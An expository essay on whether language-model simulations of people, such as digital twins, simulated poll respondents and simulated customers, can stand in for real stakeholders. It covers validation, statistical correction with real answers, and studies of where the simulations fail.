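Ye and colleagues present the audit as a way to check whether a result is stable enough to be worth comparing with reality. Passing it wouldn't make the claim true, because a program that always predicts 4% would pass every test.

The fact that every method is sensitive to something doesn't excuse the most striking result, sensitivity to the persona's format. Surveys, for example, give different results when the questions change. Ye and colleagues accept this, but point out that other fields have developed ways to deal with it. Survey respondents also read the questions, so their sensitivity to wording is part of how people behave. Real people never see the persona, so its format should have no effect.

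Another option is to average over several formats, which makes the answer depend less on any one of them. But the average of 98.2% and 23.0% is about 61%, and there is no particular reason to expect people to cooperate 61% of the time.

Cost is a better objection, at least for large simulations. Larooij and Törnberg calculate that a fairly simple run with 100 interacting agents cost about $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With a more capable model at $100 a run, it would cost $100,000. Their review gives the figure as half a million, which looks like an arithmetic error. But the objection is weak when agents don't interact. With the more capable model, and messages as short as those in the example, asking 1,000 simulated customers one question each would cost about $1,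 so the shop could test twenty versions of its simulation for $20.

### An inference is not an observation

In March 2026, the news site Axios cited a finding that a majority of people trust their doctors and nurses. The finding came from Aaru, which had simulated the people. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that the article drew criticism, partly because it didn't at first say that the finding was simulated.

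A simulated figure may well be right, but readers would mistake it for a poll result. Pollsters ask people what they think, whereas a simulation uses information collected earlier to predict what they would have said. Suppose 70% of the public trusted doctors last year, but only 55% do after a scandal last week. A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would detect the fall. A simulator whose information predates the scandal would still return something near 70%. Its operator could apply the same formula to 1,000 simulated answers and report a three-point margin, but that margin would be meaningless because nobody sampled the public.

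Information theory has an exact statement of this limit. Let θ be what people think now, D everything that went into the simulator (its training text, the personas and any other records) and S the simulated answers. The simulator's only link to the people is through D, so

I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D)

where I is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. A million simulated answers can't reveal more about the public than the inputs already contained. However, this is only an upper limit. The inputs may contain a lot that no one has worked out, and a simulator can be a cheap way to get at it.

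Key quotes Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, who concluded from the Axios episode that if he were running a campaign, he would put more money into finding a representative sample of real voters, because his competitors wouldn't have that data. New information about voters becomes more valuable when every campaign can buy much the same simulation.

A simulation also lacks new information when something unprecedented happens. Fintan Smith, co-founder of the polling company Convergent Opinion, gave Key a deliberately absurd example in which party leaders put on chicken costumes and run around Westminster hitting people. A language model has no basis for predicting how voters would react.

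Vendors reply that they can keep their simulations up to date. Jon Nash of Prime Radiant, an opinion research company, told Key that his firm can update its underlying model daily. This helps, but anything new in the predictions then comes from the new data, which someone still has to collect.

Proponents also reply that surveys aren't pure observation either. Pollsters decide whom to contact and how to weight the answers, and Key notes that some respondents now use language models to get through surveys faster. Surveys can be wrong, and on some questions a simulation might come closer to the truth. But proponents can't dismiss surveys entirely, because the studies in which simulated people did well all used real people's answers as the standard. If those answers were worthless, the evidence for simulation would be too.

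Joseph Wright, who co-founded the simulation company Semilattice, is right that a prediction can be useful without being an observation. But simulated opinion is harder to check than the weather forecasts he compares it to. Forecasters take new measurements every day and soon find out whether it rained, while the only way to find out whether most people trust their doctors is to ask them. This makes it harder for simulated opinion to win public acceptance by repeatedly proving accurate, as weather forecasts did and as Wright expects it to.

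### Who gets a say

Suppose a hospital asks its patients about a new appointment system. Besides answering, they can refuse, object that it's the wrong question, or bring up a problem no one at the hospital had thought of. If the hospital uses a model to simulate their answers instead, the patients lose that chance, and they may never learn that they were simulated.

A simulator couldn't consent to anything on patients' behalf, even if it predicted every patient's answer perfectly. Similarly, a person who agrees to one interview for a digital twin hasn't agreed to every question that a company might later ask the twin.

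Some people in the simulation business share the concern. James He, co-founder of Artificial Societies, told Key that politicians should speak to real people and feel the pain and joy of those they represent. He hopes policymakers will consult both simulated societies and the people their policies affect.

Proponents can reply that organisations make most decisions without consulting anyone. The shop was never going to ask 10,000 customers how to word an apology, so testing the wording on simulated customers takes nothing away from the real ones and may spare them a worse message. The reply works for decisions like that, but not for those where people would otherwise have had some influence. Key observes that British budget measures often seem to leak in advance, which lets the government see how the public and interest groups react. If ministers tested the measures privately on simulated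 voters instead, they could avoid some embarrassing U-turns, but real voters would lose the chance to object before the decision was made.

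## The case for limited use, checked and corrected with real people

The shop could send the voucher to 500 real customers first, measure how far off the simulator was, and adjust the forecast for everyone else. This is the middle position between believing simulated stakeholders and ignoring them. Its supporters trust a simulation only for a stated use and only after comparing it with real people, and then use those people's reactions to correct its estimates.

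*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument for limited use of simulation, checked and corrected with real people. It criticises validate-then-simulate, in which researchers show that a language model matches people in one setting and then let it replace people in another. The paper doesn't object to simulation as such, but the amount of evidence it calls for depends on what the simulation is for.

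### Finding reactions and counting them

Exploratory use aims to find reactions that nobody had considered. Suppose a simulated customer complains that the voucher will expire before the late parcel arrives, which nobody at the shop had thought of. Staff can check the expiry date in a minute, and it hardly matters whether 1% or 30% of real customers would have noticed. The shop does need evidence that the simulator finds real problems its staff would have missed, without raising too many false alarms. It can get this evidence by recording which suggestions proved correct and which real complaints came as a surprise. It shouldn't treat a short list of problems as proof that there are no others.

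Estimation means predicting how many customers will react in a given way. A plausible reaction is not enough for this, because the decision between voucher and refund depends on whether the complaint rate is above 6.7%. The shop needs to compare the predicted complaint rate with the rate among real customers, and the error has to be small enough not to change the decision.

Some uses that sound exploratory, such as the pilot studies and sample-size choices Stanford mentions, depend on estimates. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the size of the effect it is designed to detect. If a simulator overstates the effect by a factor of 3.3, as the twins in the revised 1,000-person study typically did, a researcher who relies on it will recruit about a tenth of the people needed.

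Screening many ideas on simulated people and testing the best on real ones has a similar weakness. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which Cui and colleagues repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a shop used a model with both of those rates to screen 100 changes to its message, 10 of which really affect complaints, the model would flag about 8 of those 10 and about 75 of the 90 that make no difference. Roughly one in ten of the flagged changes would be real, about the same proportion as if the shop had picked changes at random.

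That reading is harsh, because some of the effects may have been real but too small for the original samples to detect. The shop could also rank the changes by size instead of accepting every significant one. Hullman and colleagues think rankings may be more useful than absolute sizes, but warn that rankings are coarser than they look. In another set of simulations they cite, the model got the direction of 10 out of 12 effects right, and both failures were among the smaller effects. The shop should probably also test a few rejected wordings on real customers, to see whether the screening is rejecting any that work.

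### Levels of validation

A simulation can match reality at several levels:

1. People who know the stakeholders find the simulated reactions plausible.
2. The average reaction is right.
3. The distribution is right, including the share of people who react strongly.
4. Each individual's reaction is right.
5. When the action changes, the reactions change by the right amount.
6. The simulation leads to the right choice of action.

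Passing one of these tests doesn't imply passing the next. Suppose four customers rate the shop's handling of the delay from 1 to 5, and their real ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5. A simulator might write comments that convince the shop's most experienced staff and still predict a 5 for everyone. If it predicts a 3 for everyone, the average is right, but the predictions don't show that two customers are furious. If it predicts 5, 5, 1 and 1, the distribution is right too, but each rating is assigned to the wrong customer, so the shop will apologise to the wrong people.

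A simulator can predict every customer's current rating correctly and still miss the effect of a change. Suppose it correctly predicts ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. If a voucher would raise the two low ratings to 3 and the simulator still predicts 1, it can show the shop who is unhappy but not what would help. Finally, a simulator can predict the effect of a change correctly and still lead the shop to the wrong action. Suppose it predicts that a voucher will cut complaints from 11% to 6%, when the real fall is from 13% to 8%. The predicted five-point fall is right, but the predicted final rate is too low. Vouchers are cheaper than refunds only if that rate is below 6.7%, so the shop sends vouchers when refunds would have been cheaper.

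The order is not strict, since a simulator with the wrong average can still lead to the right action. A developer who cares only about choosing the right action can test for that directly by checking which past decisions the simulator would have got right.

Studies have also found gaps between the levels. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that compared two older OpenAI models with 940 people who judged 60 situations. The models' predictions correlated highly with the average human ratings but clearly differed from them in 52 of the 60 situations. At the individual level, the correlation between digital twins and the people they represented was only about 0.20 in one set of tests.

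A simulator can be right about most individuals and still lead to a wrong conclusion about groups. Suppose the shop has equal numbers of regular and new customers, and 10% of the regulars and 20% of the new customers complain. The simulator is right about 90% of the people in each group. Its errors among the regulars are all false predictions of a complaint, so it predicts that 20% of them will complain. Its errors among the new customers are all missed complaints, so it predicts 10% for them. Its overall rate of 15% is correct, but it wrongly predicts that regulars complain more often than new customers.

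Hullman and colleagues cite a less extreme case from Egami and colleagues, who used model-generated labels with 90% accuracy in a regression. The estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Ludwig and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues build on, give two conditions that would make it safe to replace people outright. The model must not have seen the test situations, or others from the same population, in training, and its errors must cancel out in whatever calculation the researcher then makes. The simulator in the last example fails the second condition because its errors depend on the type of customer. Researchers rarely check even the first condition. Of 53 studies reviewed by Anthis and colleagues, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared models with people on new situations. The second condition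 is even harder to check, because showing that the errors cancel requires already knowing the human answers.

Researchers can limit their claim to a defined set of situations. Manning and Horton define the full set they care about and draw a random sample from it for testing on people. They use part of the sample to choose the best prompts and the rest to measure accuracy. The shop might list 60 combinations of delay, remedy and customer type, and test 20 of them. It would then have a fair estimate of the simulator's accuracy across all 60, even if the model had memorised some of them, but it wouldn't know how accurate the simulator was for a remedy that wasn't on the list. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025), a blog post, argues more generally that matching people on some tasks is not enough to expect a match on related ones.

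### Correcting a simulation with real answers

If the errors don't cancel out, researchers can measure and subtract them. The usual method is prediction-powered inference, designed for scientists who have many predictions but few real measurements. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and applied it in areas including protein research, astronomy and census analysis. For a simple average, the method is a version of what survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

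The shop would use it as follows:

1. It picks n = 500 of its 10,000 customers at random, sends them the voucher and records who complains.
2. It simulates the same 500 customers, subtracts each simulated reaction from the real one (counting a complaint as 1 and no complaint as 0), and averages the differences.
3. It simulates the other N = 9,500 customers and averages their reactions.
4. It adds the two averages together.

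If y is a real reaction and f a simulated one, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f + (1/n) Σ (y − f)

where the first sum covers the 9,500 unchecked customers and the second covers the 500 checked ones.

Suppose 60 of the 500 customers complain (12%) and the simulator predicted 20 complaints (4%). The correction is +8 percentage points. If the simulator also predicts 4% for the other 9,500, the estimate is 4 + 8 = 12%, which the shop already had from its real sample. The simulation changes the estimate only when its averages for the two groups differ. If it predicts 5% for the other customers, perhaps because more of them happen to have very late parcels, the estimate rises to 13%.

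The method doesn't assume that the simulator is accurate. If it had predicted 40%, the correction would have been −28 points. But the method does require that the simulator not be trained on the 500 answers, because it would then look more accurate on those customers than it is on the rest.

### How much the simulated people add

The method removes the systematic error, but whether it also reduces the random error depends on the simulator. With the 500 real customers alone, the margin of error on the 12% is about 2.8 points. Suppose the simulator predicted that 20 of those customers would complain, and 9 of the 20 did. The correlation between real and simulated reactions is then about 0.2, and the margin on the corrected estimate is about 3.0 points, slightly worse than without the simulator, because the simulator's errors add noise.

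An improved version, *PPI++* (2023), deals with this by giving the simulation a weight λ:

mean real reaction + λ × (mean simulated reaction over N − mean simulated reaction over n)

*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) explains that with λ = 0 the shop ignores the simulator, and with λ = 1 it gets the original method. For yes-or-no outcomes such as complaints, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that any weight λ leaves the estimate unbiased, as long as the choice of weight doesn't depend on the real answers used in the calculation.

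The best weight follows from a short calculation. Let σ_y and σ_f be the standard deviations of the real and simulated reactions, and r the correlation between them. When N is much larger than n, the simulated average over N has almost no random error, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ_y² − 2λrσ_yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is smallest when λ = rσ_y/σ_f. Putting that value back in gives

σ_y²(1 − r²) / n

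With real people alone, the variance would be σ_y²/n. Adding the simulation therefore raises the effective sample size from n to n/(1 − r²).

| Correlation r | Gain in effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% |
| 0.35 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 178% |

A mediocre simulator therefore adds very little, while a very good one nearly triples the effective sample. The gain is smaller when N isn't much larger than n. *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives the variance, relative to using people alone, as 1 − (1 − π)r², where π is the share of cases with real answers. For the shop, π is 5% and r is about 0.2, so the 9,500 simulated customers add about as much information as 20 more real ones would. Even if all 20 predicted complainers had complained, r would have been only about 0.55, because the simulator misses so many other complaints.

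The correction assumes that the checked cases represent the rest. If the shop tests its voucher only on the customers with the shortest delays, it will measure the simulator's error for them and apply it to customers who waited longer. Picking the 500 at random solves this problem. When that isn't possible, researchers can reweight the sample if they know how it differs from the rest. The correction also applies only to one action at one time. The shop can't infer from an 8-point error for a voucher what the error would be for a refund, or for the same voucher next Christmas. A new simulator is easier to correct, because the shop can compare its predictions for the same 500 customers with the answers they already gave.

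The gains measured so far are modest. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) propose treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated answers as "potentially informative observations". They combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones. According to Hullman and colleagues, this raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Krsteski and colleagues had 100 human answers from each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. By the formulas above, both results correspond to a correlation of about 0.35.

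Better models should raise that figure, and better statistical methods might too. But people's inconsistency limits the gain, because no simulator can predict random fluctuation in their answers. If people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.5 and the rest is noise, even a perfect simulator could only double the effective sample size.

*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) includes a planning example, with invented data, that shows how a good simulator could improve a study. A researcher has $5,000 to measure the effect of a message, at $5 per person and one cent per simulated answer. The simulated answers correlate with the real ones at roughly 0.6 to 0.8, well above what Broska and colleagues found. Spending the whole budget on 1,000 people would give a standard error of 0.0595. The best design still spends 97% of the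 budget on people, but it recruits 970 and simulates 7,500 more under both conditions, which lowers the standard error to 0.0431. Without simulation, that would take about 1,900 people.

### What emergency officials did with a simulation

Exploratory use is harder to quantify, but *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, by Li, Das and Shirado, describes one attempt in detail. From May 2024 to August 2025, they worked with a university's emergency preparedness team, mainly with two emergency specialists and three directors, who were responsible for disaster recovery, the university's reputation and social media.

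An early prototype simulated 100 students reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The officials thought misinformation was important but distrusted the simulation because they had no way to check it. They couldn't easily get social media data from past emergencies, and some of the important conversations would have been in private channels. So the group switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which is held in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd leave.

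The officials' objections to the next versions raised useful points that had not come up in the earlier discussions of requirements. When they saw every agent moving at the same speed, one official asked about people with disabilities. Another pointed out that each graduate might have at least two relatives in the stadium. At the real ceremony in May 2025, the researchers saw the worst congestion near the family seating, where graduates were looking for their relatives. They rebuilt the simulation with about 13,000 agents, including families. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, made the agents' decisions and wrote their messages, while fixed rules moved the agents around the stadium.

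The officials judged that the new version matched an ordinary departure, which takes about 20 minutes. They then used it to compare options for an emergency. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an extra exit in the north-west corner cut by 23% the time it took for 80% of the agents to leave, while moving the volunteer coordinators made little difference. One official suggested another exit behind the stage, but it did worse in the simulation and the team dropped it.

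Before the 2025 ceremony, the officials showed volunteers recordings of an earlier version of the simulation. Afterwards they adopted new guidance for coordinators and separate procedures for different kinds of emergency. They sent the extra exit to a formal feasibility review. They didn't use the simulation to forecast what would happen in a real emergency. They found it harder to act on the results for bomb threats, where the police take charge.

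This was a sensible division of labour, though the officials trusted the simulation more than the evidence justified. The evidence that it matched an ordinary departure was mostly the opinion of people who knew the event. The officials took that as a reason to explore emergencies with it, but a crowd that fears a bomb may behave very differently from one looking for its relatives. The 23% is an untested prediction about a change, and a feasibility review seems the right place for it. Li, Das and Shirado acknowledge that they never observed a real emergency or tested whether the new procedures make anyone safer. Few institutions could spare this much staff time.

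### Gallup's tests

Gallup, the American polling company, has a better standard to check against, a probability-based panel whose members it recruits by random sampling instead of letting volunteers sign up. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Marlar and Ritter, describes the company's partnership with Simile, the firm that grew out of the 1,000-person study. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 panel members gave in-depth interviews. Simulated versions of them, built from the interviews and ordinary survey answers, then respond to new questions, and Gallup compares the estimates with those from its real panel at the level of individual respondents, whole surveys and the population.

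For general population estimates, particularly on topics close to those in the interviews, the simulated distributions were close enough to the human ones to justify further work. Marlar and Ritter give no accuracy figures, though they promise to publish later findings. Their planned tests are more informative than the published result because they address where the simulation stops being reliable. Gallup plans to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from the interview topics, and as the world changes and nobody updates the simulated people. It will also look at demographic subgroups and different question formats. Gallup describes its validation as independent, but it is also developing new simulated panels with Simile, so outsiders will want to see the accuracy figures.

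It has ruled out using simulated answers for its published population estimates or in place of real people in its tracking research. It also promises never to present simulated answers as human ones. It is mostly considering preparatory uses, such as trying out survey questions before real respondents see them.

### Whether the checks remove the saving

Hullman and colleagues ask whether their own proposal is necessary, since a researcher who has enough real answers to correct the simulation may be able to rely on those answers alone.

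The shop's pilot, which sent vouchers to 500 real customers, put the complaint rate between about 9% and 15%. Refunds are cheaper than vouchers above 6.7%, so the shop should send refunds. At a 12% complaint rate, a voucher costs £1.60 more than a refund, so the pilot cost an extra £800 but saves £15,200 on the other 9,500 customers. The simulation contributed almost nothing to that saving.

The simulation can matter in closer cases. If 42 of the 500 had complained, the real answers alone would have put the rate between 6.0% and 10.8%, and the shop still wouldn't have known which option was cheaper. A simulator with r = 0.8 could have narrowed the range to between 6.9% and 9.9%, which is enough to tell. A simulator with r = 0.2 would barely have narrowed it.

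Small gains in precision can also be worthwhile when participants are expensive to recruit. If each participant costs $5 and each prediction costs one cent, the extra 1,275 effective participants in the moral dilemmas study would be worth about $6,400, and simulating all 110,000 decisions would cost $1,100. Hullman and colleagues suggest that the added precision could justify the effort in studies of health interventions.

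Using simulation before the real test probably saves more, as when the shop cuts its 50 wordings to two. The shop may discard the best wording, but it still learns the real complaint rate for the one it sends.

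## Do simulations capture how people differ from one another?

If the shop knew which 1,200 of its 10,000 customers would complain about a voucher, it could refund those people and send vouchers to the rest. This would cost £22,400, compared with £40,000 for refunding everyone. The shop would need to predict which customers will complain, not just how many.

Those who think simulations can capture how people differ mainly cite the 1,000-person study, in which digital twins scored 85%. Sceptics cite a later and broader test, in which twins barely outperformed a model given no information about the people it was imitating. Much of the difference between the two results comes from what the researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

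### The digital-twin mega-study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies on 1,784 Americans who had already answered more than 500 questions for an earlier project. Those questions took about two and a half hours to answer and covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, biases in judgement and responses to prices. To create each person's digital twin, they put all of that person's answers in GPT-4.1's prompt. They then gave the twin and the person the same new questions.

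The new studies measured 164 preregistered outcomes, such as how willing people were to share a news story or apply for a particular job. Some of the studies reused published experiments, but others ran new ones, whose results the model can't have read.

The researchers compared the twins' answers with those of the people they simulate, using two measures. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale, so a twin that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 has an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Correlation, calculated across people for each outcome, measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers.

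For comparison, they also tried a persona with only 14 demographic facts and an empty persona with no information about the person.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None (empty persona) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On a 7-point scale, these accuracies mean the full twins were off by 1.51 points on average and the demographic twins by 1.52, a difference that is not statistically significant. The empty persona's correlation is above zero because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers varied with the version.

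The full twins did better on correlation, but 0.20 is still low. Suppose customers' annoyance and the twins' predictions both follow a bell curve, and the shop phones the 1,000 customers predicted to be most annoyed. At a correlation of 0.20, it would reach about 170 of the 1,000 customers who really are most annoyed, compared with about 150 using demographics alone and 100 by picking names at random.

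Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation was 0.23. Correlations were lower for political questions, for questions with a socially desirable answer, and when the question varied between participants. The last result is discouraging for using simulations to find out which wording suits which customer.

### How accuracy can be high when correlation is zero

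In this invented example, four customers rate from 1 to 7 how much a voucher would annoy them, and two simulators predict their answers.

| Customer | Real answer | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Cara | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Dev | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 |

Both simulators have the same average error of one point. Simulator A gets the average and the distribution right, but it identifies Ben and Dev as the annoyed customers when the annoyed customers are Cara and Dev, which is no better than guessing. Simulator B rates everyone one point too high but ranks the customers correctly. The shop should use A to estimate average annoyance and B to decide whom to phone.

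Something similar happened with one of the mega-study's outcomes, how much people felt they lacked control. Using a person's full answers instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, but raised accuracy only from 0.89 to 0.91.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then looked for patterns in the twins' errors. They describe five.

Twins are too similar to one another, which the researchers call insufficient individuation. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the generic answers the model gave with the empty persona than to the answers of the people they represented. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average distance was 0.175 from the empty persona and 0.252 from the person.

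Differences between customers matter even to a shop that only wants to predict the total number of complaints, because complaints come from the most annoyed customers. In the revised 1,000-person study, Park and colleagues found that the spread of simulated survey answers was 0.70 of the real spread when the model had only demographics, and 0.87 when it had interviews and other survey answers. Suppose annoyance follows a bell curve and the most annoyed 12% of customers complain. A simulator with the right average annoyance but only 0.70 of the spread would predict that 4.7% complain. Refunds become cheaper than vouchers at 6.7%, so the shop would wrongly send vouchers. With 0.87 of the spread, the prediction would be 8.8%, and the shop would correctly send refunds.

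When twins depart from the generic answer, they tend towards demographic stereotypes. In a study of fees and surcharges, the twins of liberal participants exaggerated those participants' support for government regulation. The full twins were only 0.132 away from the twins with demographics alone, even though they had hundreds of other answers to draw on.

Accuracy also varies between groups, which Peng and colleagues call representation bias. The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views and religious attendance. A shop that relied on these twins would predict its poorer customers' reactions less accurately than those of its richer customers.

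The fourth distortion is ideological. Twins were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted. They also gave more favourable answers about technology, showing more acceptance of hiring by algorithm and rating targeted advertising as less intrusive. If a company tested an automated hiring system on these twins, it would probably underestimate how many applicants would object.

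Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, unlike the real participants. The participants also showed the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse version of an option makes the original more popular, but the twins did not.

The results on defaults suggest that published research may also distort the twins' predictions. People often keep an option that has been preselected for them. In the mega-study, the real participants did this with a green energy plan but not with organ donation, while the twins kept the default for organ donation but not for the energy plan. Organ donation is the subject of a famous 2003 paper on defaults, and Peng and colleagues think the model was probably influenced by its training data. If the shop made the voucher the default and let customers ask for a refund instead, it would need to know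 how many would ask, and the twins did badly at this kind of prediction.

### When the persona is a group

In many simulations, the developer tells the model only that it is, say, a blind person or a woman in her twenties, and treats its answers as those of the group rather than of a particular individual.

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares such personas, played by four language models from 2023, with 3,200 people. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability, and collected 100 written answers per question from each group and each model. Some people answered as themselves and others as they imagined a member of another group would, so the researchers could check whether a model's answers were closer to members' answers or to outsiders' imitations.

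One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society today. Testing four models on six measures of similarity gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The model was significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the result for White people mostly disappeared, but the models still resembled outsiders in 27 of 48 comparisons for people with impaired vision and 32 of 48 for non-binary people. The problem did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive or to rephrase something positively.

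Wang and colleagues think this happens because writers seldom state their own identity, so text that mentions a group is often written by people outside it. For example, when GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer focused on being unable to see crowds at the border. A simulated blind customer might similarly mention blindness in every complaint but never point out that the voucher code is in an image that screen-reading software can't read.

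The models also flattened groups, meaning that their answers varied less than those of real members. Across 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible categories. This count is imperfect, because people categorised their own answers while GPT-3.5 categorised the models' answers, but nearly all the other measures of variety gave the same result. When GPT-4's output was made more random, it began to produce nonsense before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's. These models are old, but the narrow spread in the mega-study shows that flattening persisted in 2025.

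Polls allow a more direct comparison, because they give the percentage of each group that holds a view. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), the polling company Verasight compared 1,500 American adults with simulated versions of them based on their age, gender, race, education, income, location and politics. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits if simulations look bad, just as Simile benefits if they look good.

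The average error in the percentage choosing each answer ranged from 4 points with the best OpenAI model to 23 with the worst. With the best model, 39% of the simulated people approved of Donald Trump's performance as president, compared with 42% of the real ones. The average error for subgroups was about 8 points. For example, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of the real ones. A sample of 1,500 Americans would include roughly 190 Black respondents, giving a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The website FlowingData quotes an error of 30 points for Pacific Islanders, but this means less because the sample would include only a handful of them, which makes the real percentage very uncertain.

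The simulated people almost never answered "don't know". On a proposal to limit local zoning rules, which the model was unlikely to have read about, 29% of real people were unsure, 28% were in favour and 43% were against. Among the simulated people, 59% were in favour, 41% were against and nobody was unsure.

The instructions probably contributed to the missing "don't know" answers, because Morris asked the model for each persona's most likely answer. If every persona has a 3% chance of saying "don't know", that is never its most likely answer, so even a perfect model would never return it. This doesn't explain the wrong majority on zoning. When simulating customers, it is better to ask for the probability of each reaction.

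### Why the 1,000-person study scored 85%

Peng and colleagues note that twins built from the same 500 questions had previously reached a normalised accuracy of 88%, so the twins in the mega-study were not unusually poor simulations.

Normalised accuracy gives a lot of credit for predicting answers that most people share. Park and colleagues' latest analysis uses 150 survey questions. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question gets about 89 right per person. People repeat about 119 of their own answers two weeks later, so treating everyone identically gives a normalised accuracy of 89/119, or 75%. That leaves 30 answers that a twin could get right by knowing something about the person. Demographics add about 2, an interview adds 15, and an interview combined with other survey answers adds 20.

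On survey questions with ordered answers, such as how much confidence people have in an institution, the best twins' answers had an estimated correlation of 0.64 with real people's answers, far above the mega-study's 0.20. By this measure the twins still capture a good deal about individuals, and differences in scoring can't explain all of the disagreement between the studies.

The tasks explain more of the gap. The survey covers fairly stable matters such as religion, family and work, which people tend to discuss when they tell their life story. Park and colleagues estimate that interviewees state the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably don't have a supervisor at work. The mega-study tested reactions to particular headlines, job advertisements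 and products, and a personality questionnaire gives much less basis for predicting those. The questionnaire format probably doesn't explain the gap, since twins in the revised 1,000-person study did about equally well with interviews and with other survey answers.

The two projects also agree more when their tasks are similar. In Park and colleagues' economic games, where people made new choices with real money, adding interviews and survey answers didn't make the predictions more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with them, 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for a prediction that everyone would make the average choice.

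### What this means for averages, subgroups and individuals

Simulated averages are most reliable on topics that pollsters have already covered heavily. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) describes Verasight's attempt to build the best simulation it could, using census records, about 15,000 past interviews and GPT-5.4. Verasight asked the model for the probability of each answer. The results were within about 2 points of real polls on Trump's approval and voting for Congress, but 12.8 points off on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Another Verasight test, with 52 questions on subjects such as health care, education and technology, had an average error of 14.5 points.

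In the mega-study, the twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues estimate that asking only ten people would produce about the same error. A company that can question a few dozen customers about a new product will therefore usually get a better average from them than from twins.

Simulations predict subgroups less accurately than whole populations, partly because errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the total. Verasight's 2026 simulation had an average error of 6.6 points overall, but 13.8 for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, because it made each party look too evenly divided. The company's 2025 simulation made the opposite error for Black respondents, exaggerating how much they leaned against Trump. The shop couldn't fix both errors with one standard correction. To claim that new customers mind a voucher more than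 regulars do, it needs real reactions from both groups.

Predictions about individuals have some value when there are no records to learn from. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same background information, plus some participants' real answers to the question it had to predict. The model needed answers from about 180 people to match the twins' correlation. Even with 650, its correlation stayed below 0.29, so the twins' predictions are weak partly because such reactions are hard to predict from this information.

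But a weak correlation is worth very little to the shop. Identifying every complainer would save it £17,600 compared with refunding everyone. Suppose again that annoyance follows a bell curve, and that the shop knows the complaint rate is 12%. With a correlation of 0.20, it could confidently send vouchers to only about 700 customers, saving around £200. With the 0.64 that the best twins reached on survey questions, it could send them to about half its customers, saving around £6,600. To reach that correlation, it would need information as closely related to complaining as the interviews were to the survey, such as how each customer reacted to earlier delays.

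## Do simulated customers behave like real ones when an AI agent serves them?

Most of the comparisons so far concern a single answer to a fixed question. A customer talking to an AI agent responds many times, and each message affects what the agent does next. If a simulated customer supplies an order number that a real one would have to look up, the agent never has to find the order another way. The agent then looks better in the test than it is, even if every message sounds natural.

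Two studies from 2026 measure this effect by having people and language models play the same customers and talk to the same agent. Both use τ-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).

### How τ-bench works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains small simulations of an online shop and an airline. Each has a database, a written policy, and tools the agent can use to look up and change records. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

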